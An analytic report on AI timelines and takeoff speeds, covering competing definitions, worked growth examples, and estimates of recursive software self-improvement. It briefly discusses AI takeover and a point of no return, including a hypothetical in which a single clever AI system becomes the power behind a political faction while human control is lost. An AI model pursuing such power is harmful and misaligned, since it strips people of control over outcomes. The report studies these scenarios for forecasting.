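# AI timelines and takeoff speed: how they correlate and what their combinations imply

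## What timelines and takeoff speed measure

Forecasts about advanced AI usually cover when it will arrive and how fast it will go from strong to overwhelming once it gets near that point. A forecast of the arrival date is called a timeline, which is "short" if the date is within a few years and "long" if it is decades off. The period in which AI goes from strong to overwhelming is called the takeoff. Most definitions of takeoff include a starting level and a finishing level, and the finish is either AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at the level of human experts) or superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). A fast takeoff lasts about a year or less, while a slow one lasts several years, with powerful and widely useful systems visible along the way.

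Neither quantity fixes the other by definition, so there are four combinations.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines** | AGI within a few years, with a takeoff long enough to watch | AGI within a few years, with a takeoff of about a year or less |
| **Long timelines** | AGI decades away, with a takeoff that takes years | AGI decades away, with a takeoff of about a year or less |

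Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has used this table to argue that the top left corner is the safest. All four corners are coherent. The forum post *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* explains the reasoning behind two of them. Someone who thinks every small improvement in AI is hard to get will expect AGI to arrive late and gradually. Someone who thinks explosive growth needs only a modest level of ability may expect AGI to arrive soon and suddenly, before weaker systems have had time to spread through the economy. One commenter on the post gave more extreme examples, saying that one person could coherently expect an explosion next week and another a gradual takeoff between 2150 and 2200.

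Whether some corners are likelier than others is a harder matter, and the answer depends a good deal on what one measures.

### A date needs a milestone

A 2023 survey of AI academics asked about two similar-sounding milestones. The median answer was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports both figures in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and doubts that most experts have thought much about the question. Even so, the difference in wording moved the median answer by 69 years.

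*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six kinds of possible milestones: the arrival of AI with a particular ability, an effect on the physical world, AI running AI research without human involvement, the point of no return (after which human decisions no longer change the outcome), a visible AI takeover, and everyone's death. Years could separate any two of these.

The AI Futures Project deals with the problem by naming the rungs of a ladder:

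- **Automated Coder.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define this by a staffing decision. The leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** The company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** It beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is enough to automate all white-collar work.
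- **Superintelligence.** Its lead over the best humans is twice the lead that the best humans have over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A forecaster's timeline depends on the milestone being forecast. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Their probabilities for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65%. The same forecaster could therefore give a timeline of "2027" for the first milestone and "quite possibly later" for the second. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* uses another milestone, the full automation of AI research and development. In its "long timelines" case, this happens by the end of 2045, a timeline many people would once have called short.

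### Four yardsticks for takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. The US economy last took 23 years to double, from 1998 to 2021. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would involve far faster growth than the world economy has ever had. The test depends on the shape of the growth curve and doesn't set a starting level of AI ability.

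Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, instead counted the years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate 100%, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough computing power to run all the AI copies the work needs, but organisations don't need to have adopted the AI yet.

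Davidson concedes that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. One isolated success, such as self-driving cars, could be enough to reach 5%, while by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. Twenty per cent would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, since about half of a $100 trillion world economy pays for human labour. The definition's weakness is that the share of cognitive tasks AI can do is hard to measure in practice, and the list of tasks changes as the economy does. Davidson's median estimate for the whole period was about three years.

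The AI Futures Project measures takeoff as the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence. That starting point involves one occupation inside one company, so takeoff could begin before people in the rest of the economy have noticed much. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and a 60% chance that it would last less than three years.

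The philosopher Nick Bostrom's yardstick, from the book *Superintelligence*, is older and starts later. It runs from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives three bands: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. It also gives the equation that Bostrom used to think about speed:

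Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. A takeoff speeds up if the effort grows, for instance because the AI adds its own, or if improving the system gets easier.

Bostrom's vocabulary causes confusion when applied to newer debates, because a three-year takeoff is "moderate" in his bands but slow in the sense used here. Davidson moved the starting point earlier partly because he thought the larger disagreement was about the period when AI falls short of humans but already has a huge impact. He guessed that AGI would lead to superintelligence in under a year, which left less to measure in the later period. Someone can therefore expect a slow takeoff up to AGI and a fast one after it.

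Part of the apparent link between short timelines and fast takeoff also comes from where takeoff is defined to start and end. Davidson's takeoff ends at AGI, while Bostrom's begins there. Someone who expects AGI in three years and thinks Davidson's takeoff lasts five must therefore believe it began two years ago. Bostrom's definition imposes no such constraint, so AGI next year could be followed by a takeoff of any length.

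### Smoothness, ability and effect

A takeoff's length and its smoothness are separate properties. Progress can follow an unbroken curve that an observer could have extrapolated and still be over in eight months, or it can make one large jump and then stall for five years for lack of chips. *For every choice of AGI difficulty* proposes replacing "fast" and "slow" with "sudden" and "gradual", so that people stop confusing a slow takeoff with a long timeline. The aim is sensible, but the post defines "sudden" as failing Christiano's test, which a perfectly smooth curve can fail. In this report, "sudden" means only a fast takeoff that starts without strong, widely useful forerunners, for example because somebody finds one missing insight.

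Measures of takeoff speed also differ in what they track. Davidson, Bostrom and the AI Futures Project all track what AI can do (a capability takeoff), while Christiano's test tracks what AI has done to the economy (an impact takeoff). The same forum post includes a capability version of the test, which replaces "world output" with "AI capabilities". This version removes the delay between inventing something and using it, but capability has no natural unit, so a "doubling" depends entirely on the chosen measure. Davidson also considered using the time from 5% annual economic growth to 30%, which would be easy to measure. He preferred a measure based on tasks because AI's abilities could explode while bottlenecks held GDP back.

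Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, has made a broader case against using GDP as a measure. Capable AI causes growth only after a lag, and the events that people fear may need less time. The date that matters for planning is the point of no return. Speeding up the whole world economy requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, followed by new products, new factories and competition with established firms. But a single very clever system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to become the power behind a political faction. If so, humans could lose control of the outcome while the growth statistics still looked ordinary.

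Kokotajlo uses European empire as a historical parallel. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world growth did not speed up much until around 1850. The parallel is weaker than the argument it supports. One critic replied that Britain's population was already growing unusually fast by 1700, and Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported the argument less than it had seemed to.

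For takeoff, Kokotajlo would rather ask directly about conditions in the run-up to the point of no return: whether smaller AI failures come first and give warning, whether several projects are roughly level or one is far ahead, whether the systems differ from one another, whether people are worried, and whether the world has already become strange. The answers probably correlate with how gradually GDP grows, but only loosely. For example, a government might requisition a country's data centres and build an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI might be clever enough to disarm its opponents quickly but too expensive to transform the economy for years. Output would then grow gradually, and the takeoff would count as slow on Christiano's test, even though people had almost no time to react.

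The objection seems right. GDP does have one advantage over Kokotajlo's list, which is that statisticians already publish it.

### One invented history on three yardsticks

The following example shows how much these measures can differ. Its set-up follows *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a forum post that splits the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. In the example, the non-AI part stays at $100 trillion a year, while AI output starts at $0.2 trillion a year and quadruples every year. AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in year 0, but its actual output is small because firms are slow to adopt it. In year 5 it could readily automate all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence follows six months later.

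| Year | AI output ($ trillion) | World output ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 100.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 100.8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 103.2 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 112.8 |
| 4 | 51.2 | 151.2 |
| 5 | 204.8 | 304.8 |

These six years count as a slow, fast or moderate takeoff depending on whose definition is used. The takeoff is slow by Davidson's definition because it lasts five years. It is fast by Christiano's because world output first doubles within a year between years 4 and 5, after growing by only 51% over the previous four years. (If the human part grew at an ordinary 3% a year, that figure would be about two thirds, still well short of a doubling.) It is moderate by Bostrom's because going from human level to superintelligence takes six months.

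The result of Christiano's test can also change with a small change in the assumed growth rate. If AI output triples each year instead of quadrupling, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output. Over the four preceding years, total output rises from about $101 trillion to $200 trillion, and a little ordinary growth in human output makes that more than a doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. Christiano made this calculation in reply to the post, and said that his probability of a fast takeoff on his own test had risen from 30% to somewhere between 40 and 50%, with nearly all of it on cases close to the boundary. He added that some ways of measuring output would probably give a fast takeoff and others plausibly a slow one, depending on how one values AI research relative to other kinds of thinking.

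The simple sum also assumes that AI only replaces people. Where humans and AI make each other more productive, the gains appear earlier, which Christiano expects to favor a slow takeoff.

### Three senses of "correlated"

The claim that short timelines "go with" a fast or slow takeoff can be about causes, evidence or people's opinions. Later sections discuss these separately, because an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

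A causal claim is a claim that changing one quantity would change the other. A gradual takeoff might bring AGI sooner, because useful early systems could speed up AI research and attract money. Or a later arrival might make takeoff faster. Kokotajlo is drawn to this second idea because he expects vast amounts of computing power to have accumulated by then.

An evidential claim is only that learning one quantity should change one's estimate of the other. Both may depend on something else, such as how hard AGI is to build. In Davidson's framework, if AGI is easy to build, it comes sooner, and the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them is smaller. An early date is therefore a reason to expect a fast takeoff. Forethought similarly expects a slower takeoff if the automation of AI research comes late.

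The difference between a causal and an evidential link matters most to anyone who wants to intervene. Suppose late AGI goes with slow takeoff only because AGI was hard to build in the worlds where it arrives late. A government that delays an easy-to-build AGI by ten years does not make it hard to build, so the evidential link gives no reason to expect a slow takeoff.

Opinions about timelines and takeoff speed can also cluster. Christiano suggested that people who find a slow takeoff hard to imagine mostly have trouble imagining transformative AI in the 2030s rather than the 2020s. If that is right, the same people will tend to expect both short timelines and a fast takeoff. They might share a good argument for both views, or they might just read the same blogs, and a survey that only counted their opinions would not show which.

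## Does a gradual takeoff bring AGI sooner or later?

If AI becomes useful gradually, it should speed up the research that leads to AGI, so AGI should come sooner. Yet people who expect a gradual takeoff tend to expect AGI later than people who expect a sudden one, and they have a decent reason. Both views can be right, because a gradual takeoff can cause AGI to arrive sooner than it otherwise would and still be evidence that AGI is further away.

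### How useful early systems could bring AGI forward

The causal argument is mostly Paul Christiano's. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. It is easier to build a worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds AGI.
2. The worse version will still be extremely useful, including for AI research. Before AI speeds up AI development radically it will speed it up significantly, and before that slightly.
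3. Each speed-up brings forward the next system, which helps a bit more than the last one did.
4. AI therefore changes the world earlier than it would if nothing before AGI were much use.

The forum post *For every choice of AGI difficulty* adds that a gradual takeoff draws more money and people into AI development. Useful early systems attract funding, talent and chips, which produce better systems, which attract more of all three. AI that takes over people's jobs also frees some of them to work on AI. In a sudden takeoff, researchers get little help from early systems, so the same work takes longer.

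As a made-up example, suppose today's AI scores 4 on some scale of capability and AGI scores 9. Researchers working without AI help gain 1 point a year and need five years. If AI tools and the extra money raise that to 1.5 points a year, they need 5 ÷ 1.5, or about 3.3 years. The post describes this as an area under a curve. If the speed of research is plotted against time, the area up to AGI has to equal the work that AGI requires (here, 5 points), so a lower curve has to run for longer.

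Assuming a constant 1.5 understates the speedup Christiano has in mind. He described it in a long written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who defended the sudden view (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). In Christiano's slow takeoff, AI at some point doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. It might then take six months to double the speed again, and three months to double it once more. If the intervals kept halving, every later doubling would happen within a year of the first (6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12 months).

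People sometimes confuse slow takeoffs with long timelines. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the forum writer Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time on average than a sharp one, because AI contributes to AI development throughout instead of only near the end.

The argument depends on people using the early systems for AI research. Christiano granted in his exchange with Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. The early systems must also raise overall output despite bottlenecks. Christiano's doublings refer to the output of the whole field, and speeding up every step of a project except the one that holds up the rest doesn't double its output.

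### A model with a dial for suddenness

Sammy Martin turned the argument into equations in *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020). The model starts from a 2008 sketch by Yudkowsky. Computing speed was growing exponentially with time while human engineers designed the chips. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the engineers ran on those chips, so that faster chips meant faster engineers. Speed would then grow exponentially in the engineers' own time, which would pass faster and faster relative to calendar time. In the equation, computing speed reaches infinity after a finite time.

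Bostrom's version uses the formula from the previous section, optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Call the system's intelligence I, and let the outside world apply a constant optimization power c. To get the exponential growth seen so far, recalcitrance has to fall as 1/I, which gives a growth rate of cI. Once the system can improve itself, its own intelligence adds to the optimization power, making the total c + I. The growth rate is then cI + I², and the squared term causes the explosion.

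Bostrom switches that term on all at once when AGI arrives. Martin fades it in:

Growth rate of I = cI + f(I) × I²

f(I) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(I − A)))

Here A is the level of intelligence that counts as AGI, f is the fraction of the system's intelligence that it can usefully apply to improving itself, and d sets how suddenly f rises. If d is very large, f jumps from 0 to 1 at AGI, as in Bostrom's scenario. If d is 0.5 and A is 4, the value Martin gives it, f is already 0.18 when intelligence is 1 and 0.27 when it is 2, and it reaches 0.5 at AGI.

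AGI arrives at t = 1.5 on the continuous path with d at 0.5, and some time after t = 2 with a discontinuity. The continuous path therefore takes at least a quarter less time. Only this proportion matters, because the time units are arbitrary.

This is a useful illustration of Christiano's argument but almost no evidence for it, because the assumptions guarantee that the continuous path reaches AGI first. Both paths start at the same intelligence and finish at the same threshold, but below the threshold the discontinuous path grows at a rate of cI, while the continuous path grows at cI plus something positive. The result also depends on where the smoothing happens. If self-improvement began only at AGI and then built up gradually, takeoff would be smoother than Bostrom's, but AGI would arrive on the same date.

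Martin also tried a version with much stronger self-improvement and scaled it to the real economy. On the continuous path, output doubles in nine years, then in four, then in about one. On the discontinuous path, two ordinary 23-year doublings are followed abruptly by a one-year doubling. The three doublings take 14 years on the continuous path and 47 on the discontinuous one, and the continuous path passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Martin calls the scaling irresponsible, and this was the second set of parameters he tried, so the dates mean nothing. But the exercise shows that a simple model can produce the four-year doubling Christiano expects without special tuning.

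### What has to stay the same

*For every choice of AGI difficulty* was originally titled "Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines". The author changed the title after a commenter pointed out that "all else being equal" is hard to make sense of here, since any world with a gradual takeoff differs in many ways from any world with a sudden one.

The commenter listed three things one might hold fixed, and the answer depends on which one is chosen. If total research effort, including the AI's share, stays the same, then AI help only replaces human effort and AGI arrives no sooner. In the example above, both worlds take five years. If only *human* research effort stays the same, AI help adds to it and AGI arrives sooner, though the money that early systems attract can't hire more researchers. If investors' rule for deciding how much to spend stays the same, early profits also bring in more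 researchers, and the effect is largest. Christiano's argument is about this last case, which is a reasonable choice but not the only one.

Another commenter on *For every choice of AGI difficulty* argued that fixing the difficulty of AGI doesn't settle the matter either, and gave two examples. In the first, AGI would arrive in 20 years under either kind of takeoff, before counting any help from early systems. That help brings the gradual date forward, say to year 10, so the post's claim holds. In the second, AI *half* as difficult as AGI would arrive in 20 years under either kind of takeoff. AGI follows at once in the sudden world, in year 20, but takes another ten years in the gradual world and arrives in year 30. With help from early systems, the commenter has the halfway system arriving in year 10 and AGI in year 25, which is still later than in the sudden world.

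The arithmetic in the second example slightly favors the commenter's side, because it lengthens the stretch between the halfway system and AGI from 10 years to 15 without explanation. If that stretch stayed at 10 years, both worlds would reach AGI in year 20, and if AI help shortened it, the gradual world would get there first. The example does work with a weaker speed-up. If early help brings the halfway system forward only to year 15 and the last stretch still takes 10 years, the gradual world reaches AGI in year 25. So the answer depends on how strong the help is and on which milestone the two worlds share.

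Assuming that both views share a halfway milestone is closer to a forecaster's real position than assuming they share a date for AGI, because both views have to start from how good AI is now. Forecasters can observe that roughly, but they can't yet observe when AGI arrives.

The philosopher Stefan Schubert raised a blunter objection. If AGI arrives tomorrow in a sudden takeoff, a gradual takeoff couldn't have brought it sooner, because gradual takeoffs take years. The reply was that AGI is not equally hard to build in Schubert's two scenarios. People already know enough to build it in the one where it arrives tomorrow, but not in the gradual one.

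The reply is fair in itself, but it is hard to reconcile with the post's treatment of the opposite extreme. The post argues that if every small improvement in AI is hard, a sudden takeoff can't happen at all, so a gradual one still comes "sooner than never". By the same reasoning, Schubert can say that if AGI is easy enough to build by tomorrow, a gradual takeoff can't happen at all, so a sudden one comes sooner than never. The two extremes should be treated alike, and it seems best to exclude both. That means giving up "for every choice of difficulty" and limiting the claim to difficulties at which both kinds of takeoff are possible.

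A commenter noted a separate problem. Even with difficulty fixed, a gradual takeoff won't bring AGI sooner if labs in the sudden world already have as much money as they can use. This is plausible. In 2021 Christiano expected spending on AI and chip research to reach trillions of dollars a year, largely in hope of future profits, and expected the supply of skilled workers to become the main limit. Investors in a world heading for a sudden takeoff could have the same hopes even if AI had not yet produced any useful products.

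But saturation removes only the part of the effect that comes from extra money. If skilled labour is the bottleneck, AI that can do skilled research would ease it, and no amount of funding could have bought that AI in a world with a sudden takeoff. The commenter's objection works in full only if extra AI researchers also wouldn't help, for instance because every project is waiting for chips.

Another commenter doubted that faster progress would look profitable. Turning a model into a product takes time, so a lab has less reason to build a business around its current model if it expects a much better one in a few months. On this view, faster research could mean less revenue from AI before AGI. That would weaken the loop from profits to funding. The loop from AI to AI research should suffer less, because a lab can use its own model without waiting for customers.

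One reader proposed a version of the claim that avoids nearly all of this: for any given difficulty, faster growth before takeoff means shorter timelines. This is plainly true, and it makes clear that the shape of the curve doesn't determine the date by itself, since a steep straight line can reach a threshold before a shallow exponential does. Schubert agreed with the restatement and thought it showed that the original had sounded deep because it could be read as either this near-truism or a stronger claim that might be false.

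This criticism of the original is a little harsh. Whether useful early AI adds to the research people would have done anyway is a factual question. If it does, AGI comes sooner than it otherwise would have. This reasoning becomes a problem when someone uses it to forecast a date.

### Why a slow takeoff is still evidence for a later date

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, used to think that slower takeoff implied shorter timelines, for Christiano's reasons. In 2020 he noticed a consideration on the other side. Someone who expects a slow takeoff thinks AI must pass through intermediate stages before AGI, such as earning a trillion dollars a year or matching the competence of a bee. If AI hasn't yet reached such a stage, they can argue that AGI can't be close.

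People who expect a sudden takeoff can't tell much about how far away AGI is from what AI can't yet do, because they think AI may be commercially unimpressive right up until it crosses that threshold. Shlegeris concluded that slow takeoffs cause shorter timelines but are evidence for longer ones, and that arguments for a fast takeoff should, overall, move people towards earlier dates.

We can show this by extending the earlier example, in which capability is 4 today. Suppose the believer in sudden takeoff thinks that explosive growth starts at 6 and leads to AGI almost at once. Their AGI timeline then depends on when capability reaches 6.

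| Assumption | Score needed | Points gained per year | Years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeoff, same threshold as the gradual view | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Gradual takeoff | 9 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Sudden takeoff, lower threshold | 6 | 1 | 2 |

AI help with research brings AGI about 20 months sooner, in 3.3 years instead of five. This is the relevant comparison for somebody deciding whether labs should use AI in their research, because the help doesn't change the threshold for AGI.

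A forecaster who hears a convincing argument for sudden takeoff should expect AGI in two years rather than 3.3. The expected date moves about 16 months closer, even though the sudden view includes no help from AI along the way, because the forecaster doesn't know where the threshold is and the two views imply different guesses about it.

The second answer depends on how much lower the threshold is under the sudden view. Unaided research would get from 4 to about 7.3 in the 3.3 years that AGI takes under the gradual view. If the sudden view's threshold is below 7.3, it implies an earlier date. If the threshold is higher than that, believing in a sudden takeoff is a reason to expect AGI later, as the causal argument would suggest. Shlegeris's reversal therefore holds only if the threshold is a good deal lower, which "AGI will arrive suddenly" doesn't entail. Somebody could think that a sudden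 takeoff requires an insight that nobody will have for 40 years.

A forecaster who expects a sudden takeoff might well be unsure where the threshold is. If they give even odds to thresholds of 6 and 9, the average wait for AGI is 3.5 years, slightly longer than on the gradual view. But there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives within two years, which the gradual view in this example rules out. Much of the evidence's practical importance comes from that chance of early arrival.

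This evidence also becomes outdated as AI improves. If AI reaches 7 and nothing explosive has happened, a threshold of 6 was wrong, and supporters of the sudden view have to push their date back. If AI starts earning a trillion dollars a year, supporters of the slow view have one less reason to think that AGI is far off. Both camps should have changed their forecasts as AI improved, by an amount that depends on how valuable the early systems turned out to be.

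Yudkowsky had a similar complaint about Christiano's essay, which said that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky replied in their exchange that the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales, and so isn't fixed. Yudkowsky wanted a graph in which the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast curve peaks, and peaks later. This seems a more accurate picture of what the two camps expected in 2021 than a graph that gives them the same threshold. But it doesn't address the causal claim, which compares two paths to the *same* threshold. Yudkowsky also called Christiano's phrasing disingenuous, which seems unfair because Christiano was answering a different question.

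Martin conceded Shlegeris's point in August 2020, less than two months after publishing the model. The model describes different ways the world could be, so it treats the AGI threshold as fixed but unknown. To capture a forecaster's uncertainty, it would have to set a lower threshold when the discontinuity is larger. Martin thought this effect would outweigh the head start from continuous progress, so that AGI would come sooner overall with a discontinuity, but knew of no rigorous way to compare the two.

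Forecasters sometimes compare takeoff speeds by fixing the date of a milestone. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists by mid-2028, then sketches how quickly physical technology would advance on a fast view and on a slow one. Cotra admits in a footnote that the supposition is artificial. Someone who expects a slower takeoff would probably also expect the milestone to come later, which would leave more time for AI to speed things up before it arrived.

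## The case that short timelines go with a fast takeoff

The main reason to expect early AGI and a fast takeoff together is that AI automating AI research could cause both. The feedback loop that Christiano expected to bring AGI forward would continue after AGI arrives. If the loop is strong, AGI comes early and much better systems follow soon after. If it is weak, humans have to do most of the research for longer, so AGI comes later and progress after it is slower too.

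In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, early arrivals of advanced AI tend to come with fast takeoffs, partly because some of the same settings determine how much automation helps both before and after AI can do all the coding. The strength of the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, depends on its bottlenecks, which change as AI takes over more of the work.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

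The model splits AI research into two skills, coding and research taste. Coding is everything involved in running an experiment, including building the infrastructure. Research taste is skill at choosing, designing and learning from experiments, and at setting an overall research direction.

AI takes over coding first, and at that stage it is called an Automated Coder. This helps research less than one might expect. A company with unlimited programmers could set up any experiment instantly, but it would have no more chips to run experiments on and would be no better at choosing which to run. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the model gives a speed-up of about 15 times even with infinite coding labour.

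The next stage concerns research taste and ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. Its length depends on how much automated coding has sped up research, how good AI's taste is by then, and how quickly that taste improves. Better taste makes the existing chips more productive. As the model defines it, a researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much out of each experiment. Lifland therefore expects any very fast takeoff to come mostly from taste.

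After that, AI can keep improving itself without human researchers. The next milestone is a Superintelligent AI Researcher, whose lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. Superintelligence across nearly all cognitive work comes later. In some simulations, AI progresses from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the rapid self-improvement dies down, and superintelligence isn't reached until more chips are available.

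The main constraint on this last stage is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy improvements first, and they can make each one only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that researchers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and balancing model size against the amount of training data.

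### Does each doubling come faster than the last?

Suppose AI has automated all AI research, the number of chips stays fixed, and only research taste improves. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency (getting the same ability from a tenth of the computing power) then leads to AI with better taste, which raises research effort. But the next tenfold gain takes more accumulated research. With the project's median settings from December 2025, each tenfold gain multiplies research effort by about 1.8 and the research needed by about 2.1, so progress slows down.

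The project summarises this in a ratio, b, which is the length of each doubling of research speed divided by the length of the doubling before it:

b = 2^(β/M − 1)

When software efficiency grows tenfold, research effort grows by M factors of ten, and accumulated research has to grow by β factors of ten to produce that gain. The median settings put M at 0.248 and β at 0.315, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last (b, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, is about 1.2). If M is larger than β, b falls below 1 and the doublings get shorter, which the project calls a "taste-only singularity".

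The project assumed a b of roughly 0.7 in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. The table compares the two values, assuming the first doubling takes 12 months in both cases.

| Research speed reached | Months for this doubling, b = 0.7 | Months for this doubling, b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 times | 8.4 | 14.4 |
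| 8 times | 5.9 | 17.3 |
| 16 times | 4.1 | 20.7 |
| 32 times | 2.9 | 24.9 |
| **Total** | **33** | **89** |

The gap widens after that. At b = 0.7, the doublings never take more than 40 months in total, however many there are, so all the remaining ones would fit into the next seven months, though in reality software would reach its limits first. At b = 1.2, another five doublings would take more than 18 years.

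In December 2025, b was below 1 in 38% of the project's simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. These figures are only as reliable as the estimates of M and β. The forecasters estimated M by asking people how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, then looking at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. They estimated β by fitting the model to the history of AI progress. The rate at which taste improves seems the least certain part, because research taste might not improve the way the other skills did.

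A value of b above 1 doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff either. If the first doubling took 4.5 months instead of 12, five doublings at b = 1.2 would take about 33 months, the same as in the b = 0.7 column. The supply of chips also grows during a real takeoff, and b leaves that out.

The time needed to retrain models, however, slows takeoff. A better training algorithm does little for research until somebody has trained a model with it, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can take three months or more. In the table, the fifth doubling at b = 0.7 takes 2.9 months, so by then research speed would have to double within a single training run.

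There may be ways around the retraining bottleneck. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude that a runaway loop could still happen despite it. Developers can keep improving an existing model with further training, for instance, and more efficient algorithms shorten the training run needed to reach a given level of capability. Nobody knows how far these methods can go. The AI Futures Project's forecasters left retraining out of their model until 2026, and adding it made the modeled takeoff somewhat slower.

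The time needed to retrain models also weakens the link between early arrival and fast takeoff. A three-month wait does little to delay AGI while research speed takes years to double, but it makes takeoff much slower once a doubling takes three months.

### Estimates of a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is AI improving its own software at an accelerating rate without more hardware. Most estimates of its likelihood use r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software means more research, so each doubling of software takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1. In the taste-only case above, r is M/β, or about 0.8.

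*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) collects several estimates from past efficiency gains, including 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for problem solvers. These estimates vary widely, and all four measure only how efficiently software does something it could already do.

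In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from this kind of data. They adjust r upward because better software also lets AI do new things, and downward because the supply of computing power for experiments is limited. They convert every improvement into an equivalent number of extra researchers working in parallel. Their central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

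That range covers almost every view in the debate. An r of 1.2 corresponds to a b of 0.89. If the first doubling takes 12 months, five doublings would then take four years. They would take 28 months with an r of 3.6 and about 98 years with an r of 0.4.

Davidson and Houlden also estimated how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which affects how big the explosion gets. They asked people how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain, then had others review the answers. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them agreed that the true uncertainty about this limit was far wider than the range they simulated, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

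The AI Futures Project objects to measuring everything in parallel workers and considers research taste a more natural unit. This criticism seems fair, since a thousand mediocre researchers might never have the idea that one very good researcher would. But there are data on efficiency, whereas the project has to infer how fast taste improves.

Chan and colleagues use newer estimates of r to work out how fast an explosion might be. The central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% ranges for two of the three extend below 1. Averaging the underlying figures, they find that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months. This assumes full automation, a constant r and no other bottlenecks.

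Estimates of r from past data may also be too high. Researchers found better algorithms while computing power was growing very fast, and some of those algorithms only work well at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. If the number of chips had stayed fixed, the same research effort might have led to less progress.

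Tadepalli makes a different complaint, that standard models treat better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much research AI does with a given number of chips).

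An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do hold up everything else. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks. Each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide ranges that include values below 1 for both. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations, and the outcome depends mostly on efficiency. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, and in 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest.

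Davidson and colleagues also put the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50%. They raise this to 75% if AI improves chip designs too, and to 90% if AI and robots also build the chips. Factories take time, though, so the higher figures are weaker evidence for a takeoff that lasts less than a year.

The 49% and 50% estimates both depend heavily on the same sparse record of past algorithmic progress. An error in that record would affect both, so their agreement is limited evidence that they are right.

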